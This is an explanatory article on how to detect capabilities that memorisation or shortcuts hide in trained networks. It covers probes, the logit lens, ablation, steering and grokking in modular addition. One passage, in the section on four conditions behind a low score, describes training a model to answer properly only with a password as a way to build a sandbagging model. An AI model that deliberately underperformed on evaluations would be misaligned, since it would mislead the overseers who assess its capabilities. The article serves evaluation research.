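# Detecting General Capabilities Masked by Shortcuts and Memorisation in Trained Models

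## What it means for a capability to be present but masked

A capability is masked when a trained model has a mechanism that can perform a task, but a different mechanism determines its output. That other mechanism may be recall of a memorised answer or a shortcut that happened to fit the training examples. The model then answers wrongly, and its test score looks the same as that of a model that never learned the task. This matters to anyone who uses test scores to judge how well a network has generalised or whether a language model could help with something dangerous.

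An earlier version of this idea appears in linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in 1965 distinguished competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, the speaker's use of it on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They argue that researchers apply the distinction in only one direction, suspecting that a model with a good score cheated but rarely that a model with a bad score could have done better. In plainer terms, a model's capability is what people can get it to do with its existing machinery, and its expressed performance is its score under ordinary testing.

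Masking is only one reason why a model may perform badly at a task it is capable of doing. Sometimes the cause is the form of the question. A model may do badly when a prompt asks which of two sentences is more grammatical, but still assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied". Sometimes the model can't do enough computation before it answers. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave GPT-5.4 descriptions of queues of 4 to 1,024 people and asked whether one person stood in front of another. The model got 77.1% right with reasoning switched off and 99.9% with reasoning effort set to high. Millière and Rathkopf call the remaining case mechanistic interference, in which a network has learned a mechanism for solving a problem but a separate process interferes with it. Their example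 is a small network that has a general method for modular addition while memorised answers still lower its test score.

This does not mean that every failing model should get the benefit of the doubt. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on whether language models have minds, sensibly proposes that one may credit a failing model with a capacity if a plausible explanation of the failure is better than the explanation that the capacity is missing. It is easy to blame a memorised answer, but that explanation has little support until somebody finds the answer, which usually requires looking inside the model.

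### How a transformer arrives at an answer

A neural network is a series of arithmetic steps that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The steps come in layers, and each layer works on the results of earlier layers. The intermediate results for a given input are called activations.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, at each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text; blocks called multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, transform the information at a single position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal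 computations of networks, write the stream after layer *L* as a plain sum:

*h_L* = *h*₀ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), for *k* = 1 to *L*

Here *h*₀ represents the input token, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLPs. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. To get probabilities, the model raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Image classifiers usually end in much the same way, with one logit for each class of object.

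Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding matrix is linear, each component adds separately to each logit. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates this, but for any one input it mostly multiplies all the contributions by a common factor. Researchers can therefore estimate how much of an answer's logit came from a particular pathway, meaning a set of components or weight directions through which one mechanism affects the output. They call a pathway a circuit once they have identified its parts and the connections between them.

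### Two pathways, one answer

Take a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a network with two pathways. The memorising pathway adds 4 to the logit of the wrong answer. The general pathway, which works the problem out, adds 3 to the logit of the right answer. Neither adds anything else. The right answer then has probability

*e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*⁴) ≈ 0.27

and the network, which outputs the likelier answer, gets the question wrong. Without the memorising pathway the wrong answer's logit drops to 0, and the right answer's probability becomes

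*e*³ / (*e*³ + *e*⁰) ≈ 0.95.

The general pathway was the same in both calculations.

Now let the general pathway grow during training while the memorising pathway stays at 4, and suppose every test question has these same logits.

| General pathway's logit | Probability of the right answer | Test accuracy | Probability without the memorising pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0% | 0.73 |
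| 2 | 0.12 | 0% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 100% | 0.99 |

As the general pathway goes from 0 to 3, it changes from absent to nearly reliable, but accuracy stays the same. Past 4, accuracy jumps to 100%, although nothing inside the model has changed suddenly. (Grokking, a late jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become perfect, can look like this from outside.) The probability column shows some of the change before accuracy jumps, which is a reason to record probabilities as well as right and wrong answers. In the top row, where there is no general pathway, deleting the memorising pathway still raises the probability of the right answer from 0.02 to 0.50. This is not evidence of a capability, because 0.50 is chance on a two-way question.

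Real models also show the right answer slowly gaining on the winning answer while the output is still wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks, inserted some distracting text and then asked for one person's task. Among the questions that the 1.4-billion-parameter model got wrong, the median gap between the winning logit and the right answer's logit fell from 2.94 at training step 1,000 to 1.63 at step 143,000. The model missed different questions at the two points, so the figures do not follow the same errors over time.

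### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the correct answer. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is in the activations in a form that a simple classifier can extract. However, the model's later layers may not use that information, and the probe may be relying on something correlated with the property, such as a word's frequency when the property is its part of speech. If the probe fails, that is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it.

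To test whether the model uses the information a probe found, an experimenter can erase it by subtracting from the activation *h* its component along the probe's direction *w*, then running the rest of the model. A drop in performance suggests that the model relied on the information, provided the erasure removed nothing else. The absence of a drop is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

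Even if a probe on a model's activations finds the right answer to every question the model gets wrong, that does not show that the answer was lost on the way to the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple counterexample. Let the correct label *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's logits for labels 0 and 1 be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second logit is always −2 or −1, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong whenever *Z* is 1. A probe on the activations can get all of these errors right, but so can a classifier that reads only the logits, because the second logit still determines *Z*. They also compared the two kinds of classifier on 193 late errors of the Pythia model. The one that read the final activations identified the correct task 14% of the time and the one that read only the logits 18%, and the difference in their prediction losses was indistinguishable from zero.

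The logit lens reads intermediate layers without training anything. The experimenter applies the model's own unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through, as if the computation ended there. If the general pathway of the example writes at layer 5 and the memorising pathway at layer 9, the lens gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 after layer 5 and 0.27 after layer 9, which shows both that the capability is present and the depth at which it is overridden. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, argue that a correct reading is stronger evidence than a correct probe, because the answer lies along a direction that the model itself decodes at the end. That seems right, though the lens only observes the computation and does not intervene in it. It can also miss information that early layers store in a format the unembedding matrix does not fit.

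Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. Two ablations can help test a claim that a capability is masked. Removing the suspected masking mechanism should make the model answer correctly, and removing the suspected general mechanism as well should make it stop. If the second removal makes no difference, the correct answers came from something other than the suspected general mechanism.

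The simplest ablation sets the component's output to zero. But later layers were trained with that component active. If its output is normally far from zero, they receive an input unlike any they had in training, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the component's function. Halawi and colleagues raise this problem with their own experiments and suggest substituting the component's average output. In the two-pathway example, suppose the memorising pathway pushes each answer equally often across many questions, so its average output is 2 for both answers. Adding 2 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities, so the right answer again gets 0.95. If the example had later layers, they would receive an input of ordinary size.

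Any damage to a network will change some of its answers, sometimes for the better. To check whether an effect is specific to the component they removed, experimenters run a control ablation, in which they remove a random component of the same size. Halawi and colleagues removed five attention heads from the language model GPT-J that they suspected of copying false answers from the prompt, and compared the result with removing five random heads. Removing the suspected heads restored on average 38.9% of the accuracy the model lost when its prompt contained false examples, whereas removing the random heads barely helped and sometimes reduced accuracy further. Without this comparison, the improvement could have meant only that GPT-J does better with fewer late attention heads of any kind. Barez and colleagues recommend controls of matched size as a routine part of testing whether a component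 is necessary.

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input or in another model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter reruns the Colosseum prompt but inserts the activation from the Eiffel Tower run at one layer and one position. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If nothing changes, the relevant information was elsewhere. A successful patch locates information, but it does not show that the Colosseum run contained "Paris", because the experimenter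 inserted it.

Steering adds a chosen vector *v* to the activations *h* while the model runs, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. *v* is often the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted one. If steering reliably shifts the behaviour, the direction can influence it, but the model may not use that direction when it runs normally.

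Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Because it changes the model's weights, it can bring out capabilities that no prompt can, but it can also create new ones. Fine-tuning, prompting and steering are all forms of elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full performance on a task.

### Four conditions behind a low score

A failing model may be in any of four conditions, and the two-pathway example can represent them all by varying the general pathway.

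| Condition | General pathway's logit | Right answer's probability | Without the memorising pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | 3 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Partly dismantled | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| Present but unreachable by ordinary prompts | 0, or 3 with the right trigger | 0.02 | 0.50, or 0.95 with the trigger |
| Absent | 0 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

A masked capability can be fully recovered by removing the shortcut or memorisation that competes with it. If the capability has been partly dismantled, perhaps because later training overwrote some of its machinery, this removal recovers only part of it. What remains may still show in the model relearning the task faster than a model that never had the capability. The difference between masked and partly dismantled capabilities is a matter of degree.

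A capability can be intact but unused because ordinary prompts do not elicit it. Developers can create this condition deliberately, for instance by training a language model to answer certain questions properly only when the prompt contains a password. This is one way to build a model that sandbags (performs below its capability on an evaluation). On ordinary prompts, such a capability matches an absent one in every column of the table, and ablating the memorising pathway does not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires searching for the capability with other prompts, steering or fine-tuning, and a search that finds nothing may have been too short. Barez and colleagues make the strong claim that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but can never verify that it is absent. Examining a model's internals can in principle help establish absence, but current methods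 rarely account for everything a large model computes.

Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a capability is masked or absent. When Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" in otherwise identical puzzles, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.9%. It answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. The model may have a sound grasp of ordering that is masked by a bias towards "yes". It is equally possible that it misread the left/right sentences and had no sound capability to mask. Jiang and Zhai say that such paired answers do not locate the failure inside the model.

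### Revealing a capability and supplying one

Every tool for detecting a masked capability adds something from outside the model, and that addition may include the right answer. If it does, the experimenter has supplied the capability that the experiment seemed to reveal.

Ablation introduces the least outside information, because it only removes parts of the model. But a researcher who tries ablating hundreds of components and selects whichever one raises the score has used the correct answers to make the choice. Choosing components on one set of questions and testing on another avoids this. Halawi and colleagues chose five attention heads using an artificial word-sorting task, then measured the effect of removing them on 14 other datasets.

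A probe brings in labelled examples and some learning ability of its own. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes the worry that a large probe may "learn the task", in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the model. One check is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from the real one. Another is to run the probe on an untrained network. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, did this with several image classifiers. The untrained networks' own answers were at chance, but the probe scored well above chance because it had built a usable classifier from their random features. Above-chance probe accuracy on a trained network is therefore not enough to show that training put anything there. The accuracy also has to be higher than the probe achieves on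 the untrained network.

The result of steering depends on where the vector came from. Ravulapalli and Chadha showed this by trying to correct the Pythia model's errors with three kinds of push, all of the same strength. One went towards the answer the experimenters knew to be right, another towards whatever answer a probe read from the model's own activations, right or wrong, and the third in a random direction.

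| Training step | Errors | Repaired by push to known answer | Repaired by push to probe's answer | Repaired by random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, pushing the model towards the known answer repaired 80% of the errors. This does not show that the model had a nearly complete hidden ability, because most of the information came from the answer key. When a probe read the target from the model's own activations instead, the pushes repaired 19% of the errors. They also spoiled some answers that had been right, so overall accuracy fell slightly, from 25.5% to 23.8%. By the end of training, pushing towards the probe's target repaired 64% of the errors and raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. This is much better evidence that the model held the answers, but it is not conclusive. The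 probe learned from labelled examples how to turn activations into an answer, and the unmodified model may have no such step.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case because it brings in training data and can alter any part of the network. In the example of the two pathways, the memorising one starts at 4 and the general one at 3. Fine-tuning might weaken the memorising pathway to 1 and leave the general one alone, which would uncover an ability the model already had. It might instead strengthen the general pathway to 6, which would make the ability stronger than it was before. In both cases the right answer leads by 2, its probability is 0.88, and the test scores are identical. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring what each pathway contributed before and after the training.

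## Modular addition: a general rule that forms before test accuracy rises

In small networks that learn arithmetic, researchers can measure almost exactly what each pathway contributes, because they know the formulas for the general algorithm. The usual task is modular addition, in which sums wrap round at a fixed number *P*. On a clock face, for example, *P* = 12 and 9 + 5 = 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks in tables of such operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols themselves didn't show that 7 follows 6. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half hardly moved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues named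 this late jump grokking.

The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. Some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, never generalised within the allotted training, even when the network saw 95% of the table. For a long time, a network that fails to generalise has the same scores as one that will eventually grok, with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, points out that loss and accuracy do not predict which outcome is coming. During the wait, the general capability could be absent, or it could be present but masked by memorised answers.

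### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, answered this for modular addition by working out what the finished network computes and then looking for the same computation earlier in training. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to take two numbers *a* and *b* and output *a* + *b* modulo *P*, where *P* = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on the rest. Test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

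The algorithm can be pictured as rotation around a circle. The numbers 0 to *P* − 1 are evenly spaced around the circle, with *a* at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π/*P*. Adding *b* rotates by a further *wb*. A full turn leads back to 0, so sums of *P* or more wrap around, as modular addition requires.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

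cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then has to score every candidate answer *c*. Rotating back by *wc* means applying the first identity again, to the angles *w*(*a*+*b*) and −*wc*. Since cos(−*wc*) = cos(*wc*) and sin(−*wc*) = −sin(*wc*), this gives

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*).

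The left side equals 1 when *c* is the correct sum modulo *P* and is smaller for every other *c*. The right side is a weighted sum of two numbers the network has already computed. The weights, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*), depend only on the candidate *c*, so a fixed output matrix can compute the sum.

Take *P* = 5, so that each step around the circle is 72°, and add 3 and 4. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59, and 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The first two identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum. These belong to the angle 144°, which is the position of 2. The scores for the five candidates are:

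| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

The highest score goes to 2, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer would score only about 0.0015 higher than its nearest neighbours. The network widens this gap by using several circles at once, with angles *w_k* = 2π*k*/113 for different whole numbers *k*, and adding up the scores. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the values of *k* were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies. An answer that is off by 8 gets a score of 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the correct answer totals 5 and this one totals about 1.4.

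The transformer's embedding matrix, which turns each input symbol into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of *a* and *b*. The identities also need products such as cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*), which two of the attention heads produce. A head multiplies an attention weight by the content it copies, and both depend on the input numbers. The MLP continues the calculation, and 433 of its 512 neurons closely follow a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency. The output weights then read the sums from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency.

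Nanda and colleagues tested this account with ablations. When they kept only the ten directions, the test loss fell by half. (The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer.) When they removed only those directions, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one key frequency from the logits seriously worsened performance, whereas removing other frequencies as a control did not.

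### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network uses, Nanda and colleagues could ask how much of the work those frequencies did at every earlier point in training. For each candidate answer *c*, the network's logits on all 113 × 113 pairs form a table. A Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in *a* and *b*. Twenty of these waves belong to the general algorithm, four for each key frequency: the products of cos(*w_k a*) or sin(*w_k a*) with cos(*w_k b*) or sin(*w_k b*). Let *z* be the complete logits, *z*_key the part made of these twenty waves, and *z*₀ the constant part that doesn't vary with *a* and *b*. The two measures are then

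restricted loss = Loss(*z*₀ + *z*_key)

excluded loss = Loss on training pairs(*z* − *z*_key).

Restricted loss is the loss after ablating everything except the general algorithm's waves. If restricted loss is low, those waves are enough to answer correctly. Excluded loss is the loss after ablating only those waves, and it is measured only on training pairs because the network may have memorised them. If excluded loss is low, the network can still answer its training questions without the general algorithm. These measures can separate the general algorithm from memorisation because a memorised table has no regular pattern, so it spreads across thousands of waves. Removing twenty waves hardly affects the table, and keeping only twenty removes nearly all of it.

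| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For 8,000 epochs in the middle of training, neither training loss nor test loss changed much. The rising excluded loss shows that the network was meanwhile shifting from memorisation to the general circuit to answer the training examples. By the end of this phase the general circuit was in place, but test answers were still poor because the memorised component still added large, arbitrary logits on pairs outside the training set. Test loss dropped only in the cleanup phase, when the network removed that component. Four more runs from different random starting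 weights went through the same three phases. All of them finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but their later phases came at different times.

This is a clear case of a masked capability, although the circuit is incomplete for much of the plateau. The network has part of the addition circuit at epoch 2,000 and nearly all of it at epoch 9,000.

The ablation could itself create the ability it seems to reveal. Suppose a pure lookup table gives the right answer a logit of 20 on the 30% of pairs it has stored, and gives every answer 0 on the other pairs, about which it has no information. Keeping only the twenty key waves spreads the stored answers across the entire table. The right answer then gets a logit of about 0.5 on every pair, including those never stored, and most wrong answers get less. Restricted accuracy would therefore be high, but restricted loss would be about 4.2, little better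 than the 4.7 from guessing, because the logits are so small. This makes loss the safer measure here. Excluded loss provides a second check, since it rises only if the network's own answers come to depend on the key waves. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) use a similar projection in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and warn of the same bias. Both circuits raise the right answer's logit on training pairs, so the projection tends to attribute some of the memorising circuit's effect to the general circuit.

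### Why the general circuit takes over

A network that already answers every training question correctly seems to have no reason to change. Varma and colleagues explain why it does by looking at the complete quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + α · ½‖θ‖²

Here θ is the set of all the network's weights and ‖θ‖ is their norm, or overall size. The second term is weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and α sets its strength. The prediction loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it a little by making the right answers' logits larger. Larger logits usually require larger weights, which the penalty opposes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit more efficient if it produces a given logit with a smaller weight norm. If two circuits in the network both answer the training questions, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient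 one and weakening the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit needs additional weight for nearly every new example, whereas a circuit that adds correctly handles new examples with no extra weight. Suppose that the general circuit needs 100 units of squared weight to produce a certain logit, regardless of the number of examples, and the memorising circuit needs 0.1 units per example. The memorising circuit then needs less weight below 1,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this crossover point the critical dataset size.

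For a delay to occur, the general circuit must be slower to learn as well as more efficient, so that the memorising circuit dominates first. Varma and colleagues showed this in a small simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two lookup tables, a general one with correct test answers and a memorising one with wrong test answers. When the general table was both more efficient and slower to learn, test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the general table was less efficient, test loss never fell. When the two tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay.

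They also measured efficiency in real networks. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorise, and others on large datasets, so that these used almost only the general circuit. In the second group, they checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the trigonometric waves. As the dataset grew, only the memorising networks needed more weight to produce the same logit.

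The theory predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network that has learned to add continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes the more efficient solution again, and test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it ungrokking. They took networks with 100% test accuracy and continued to train them on between 390 and 1,494 of the original pairs, adding no new or conflicting examples. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. The subset size at which test accuracy fell was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. The theory predicts this too, because the strength of weight decay doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

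An ungrokked network has the same scores as one that has not yet grokked, but the two probably differ inside. During ungrokking, training moves weight from the general circuit to the memorising one, which weakens the capability as well as masking it. As Varma and colleagues reduced the dataset, the general circuit's contribution to the correct answer's logit, relative to the memorising circuit's, shrank smoothly over six orders of magnitude. Removing the memorised answers from a network at the bottom of that range would probably recover little of the capability.

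In theory, networks trained at intermediate training-set sizes can keep a mixture of both circuits and reach middling test accuracy. Of 200 runs aimed at this range, at least six did so, one with 83% accuracy. The results of the same experiments do not fit a single critical size. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, but networks that had already learned to add still had about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. The starting weights and the course of training affect which version of each circuit a network finds, and some versions are more efficient than others.

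The theory is also incomplete, as Varma and colleagues acknowledge, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. The run on division modulo 97 is an example. They suggest that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay decreases. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks with no regularisation did not grok, but several did with dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) instead of weight decay. Weight decay therefore seems to be one of several pressures that can remove a memorised solution.

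### A shorter hidden phase on other tasks

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) found a similar competition on sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the numbers at three fixed positions. The network has to learn those positions from 1,000 examples. To find the part of the network that determined its answers, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons from smallest to largest for as long as the predictions on a set of inputs stayed the same. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the 1,000-neuron hidden layer. Afterwards, six neurons were enough to produce the same predictions in three runs, and eight were enough in the other two.

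The timing differed from that in modular addition. Merrill and colleagues tracked the average weight of the neurons that would end up in the small subnetwork and compared it with the averages for the rest of the network and for a random control group of the same size. All three were similar until slightly before test accuracy jumped. So for most of the plateau there was no sign that the final mechanism had begun to dominate, and the capability was probably closer to absent than to masked.

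Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, report a similarly short warning on another task, deciding whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). In one run, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 but did not reach 95% test accuracy until epoch 9,625. Restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss did. A long plateau in test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the network already has the finished capability.

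Merrill and colleagues also showed that the early solution is not always pure memorisation. Before a transformer grokked addition, its test accuracy was already above chance, at about the level it would reach by reusing its memorised answer to 3 + 5 for 5 + 3. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was near zero. The network had apparently learned the general rule that order doesn't matter in addition well before it learned to add.

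### Model size and the form of the circuit

The efficiency theory explains which circuit eventually dominates, but whether there is a masked phase also depends on which circuit the network learns first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured separately how quickly they memorised and generalised. They defined memorisation time as the number of epochs a model needed to fit random labels with the same information content as the real training set, and generalisation time as the number it needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen divisions.

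Small models generalised faster than they memorised, and they learned to divide with no delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise the table. Generalisation time and memorisation time both fell as models grew, but memorisation time fell more steeply, and beyond a certain size the models memorised first and then grokked. Across ten values of *P*, the model size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, though grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than the crossing point predicted.

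Song and Ye also extrapolated to larger tables and predicted that above *P* ≈ 168 no model of any size would grok consistently. They still found five cases at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Their measure of generalisation time is imperfect because a model learning real division may be memorising at the same time. The main result still matters for evaluation because large models memorise quickly, which gives memorised answers more opportunity to mask a general rule than in a small model trained on the same data.

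The small subnetworks of Merrill and colleagues might suggest looking for a general circuit by looking for sparsity, but Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, show why that can fail. They trained networks with 256 neurons in each of two hidden layers on addition modulo 31, and estimated how many neurons in the first layer took part. If *a_j* is the size of neuron *j*'s outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

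(Σ *a_j*)² / Σ *a_j*².

The effective number is 100 if 100 neurons have equal outgoing weights and the rest have none. With Adam, a standard optimiser, it was about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the training signal so that every neuron in that layer received an equally strong signal, it rose to about 254. Both kinds of network used the same trigonometric algorithm, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%.

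With the standard method, the circuit shrank during the delay before grokking. The effective number of neurons fell from 99.7% of the layer when the network first fitted its training data to 59–67% when test accuracy reached 95%. Networks trained with the equalised method generalised without this concentration, so an evaluator who treated sparsity as the sign of a general rule would miss the rule in them. Pruning, the method Merrill and colleagues used, can also leave different numbers of neurons in networks that compute the same thing. In layers of 2,048 neurons, one pruning method left 33 to 98 in the standard networks and 138 to 229 in the equalised ones. The frequencies in the logits are a better sign of the rule because they reflect the algorithm more directly than the number of neurons does.

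### Grokking without the expected circuit

A late jump in test accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the expected mechanism has formed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* using questions that combine two facts. For example, a model that has learned that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should be able to say when Barack's wife was born. They trained transformers on all 40,000 individual facts about an artificial world, but left 2,000 of those facts out of the combined training questions. Then they tested the transformers on combined questions that needed those 2,000 facts. The transformers reused the same weights in successive layers, which makes chaining facts easier.

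He and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether the linking entity, Michelle in the example, appeared in the middle layers. A model trained in the ordinary way fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to produce the correct linking entity on the new questions, but its final answers did not stabilise until about a million steps. Between those points, the model often completed only the first half of the reasoning. The capability was still unfinished, and removing a competing memorised answer would not have completed it.

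They then trained another model with extra combined questions, so that it saw each of the 2,000 facts in both positions. This model learned within 300,000 steps, without the long grokking period, and used the same route through the linking entity. He and colleagues conclude that the route forms early, for facts the model has seen in combination, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it. If so, the model already has a general procedure during the plateau but cannot yet apply it to some of its stored facts.

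In a third version, the extra questions covered the 2,000 facts only in the second position. Test accuracy again rose late and looked like grokking, but the logit lens did not show the linking entity in the middle layers when the model answered correctly. He and colleagues call this fake grokking. The logit lens can miss information, so this alone is weak evidence that the route was absent. Training the models on 2,000 new facts gave better evidence. The models with the expected route could then often combine a new fact in the first position with an old one in the second, while the fake-grokked models memorised the new facts but did not learn to reason with them. Even the models with the expected route failed when the new fact came second, so their procedure was less general than their test scores suggested.

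### Measures built after the fact

Nanda and colleagues found the general circuit at epoch 5,000 by using frequencies they had read from the network at epoch 40,000. An evaluator who has only an unfinished network doesn't have those later frequencies, and can't simply reuse those of another finished network, because the key frequencies differ from run to run. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually derive progress measures, which are internal quantities that track a capability before it shows in test scores, from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots.

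Two methods avoid the need to know the finished network's key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest, and they report that the resulting curves look broadly similar. Varma and colleagues project onto all the frequencies at once. But both methods require knowing that the network will solve the task with waves. This is now well known for modular addition, but nobody has a comparable description of the algorithm for most things a language model can do. Even for modular addition, the analysis took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that it provides no threshold for predicting when test accuracy will jump.

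Some researchers have therefore looked for signals that do not depend on the task. *Two Speeds of Learning*, a 2026 paper on grokking, offers measures that show hidden progress on parity, modular addition and related tasks without any analysis of the algorithm, but they are harder to interpret in terms of what the network has learned. The timing of such signals also varies widely. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, cites a measure of synchronisation in the Fourier circuit that reaches its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. In Truong's own experiments, the effective rank of the embedding matrix, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after grokking. An evaluator who waited for that kind of simplification would notice the general rule only after test accuracy had risen.

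Lin and Wang tried a more direct test. They briefly raised or lowered weight decay at many points on the plateau, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early on, the size of the change had no consistent effect. Later, while test accuracy was still at chance, larger increases reliably brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it. This shows that training had entered a different stage before the scores changed, but not that the network could already do the task. The test is also of little use for forecasting, because each copy of the network must be trained until it generalises, and a single run required 3,310 copies.

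## Networks trained on wrong labels

The addition networks in the previous section memorised correct sums, so on training pairs the memorised answer matched the rule's answer, and the output could not show which pathway had produced it. Deliberately wrong labels remove this ambiguity. If the training set lists 3 + 5 as 41, a network that answers 41 is using the memorised label, while one that answers 8 is applying the rule. Testing the network on unseen pairs, scored against the correct sums, shows how well the rule works beyond the training set.

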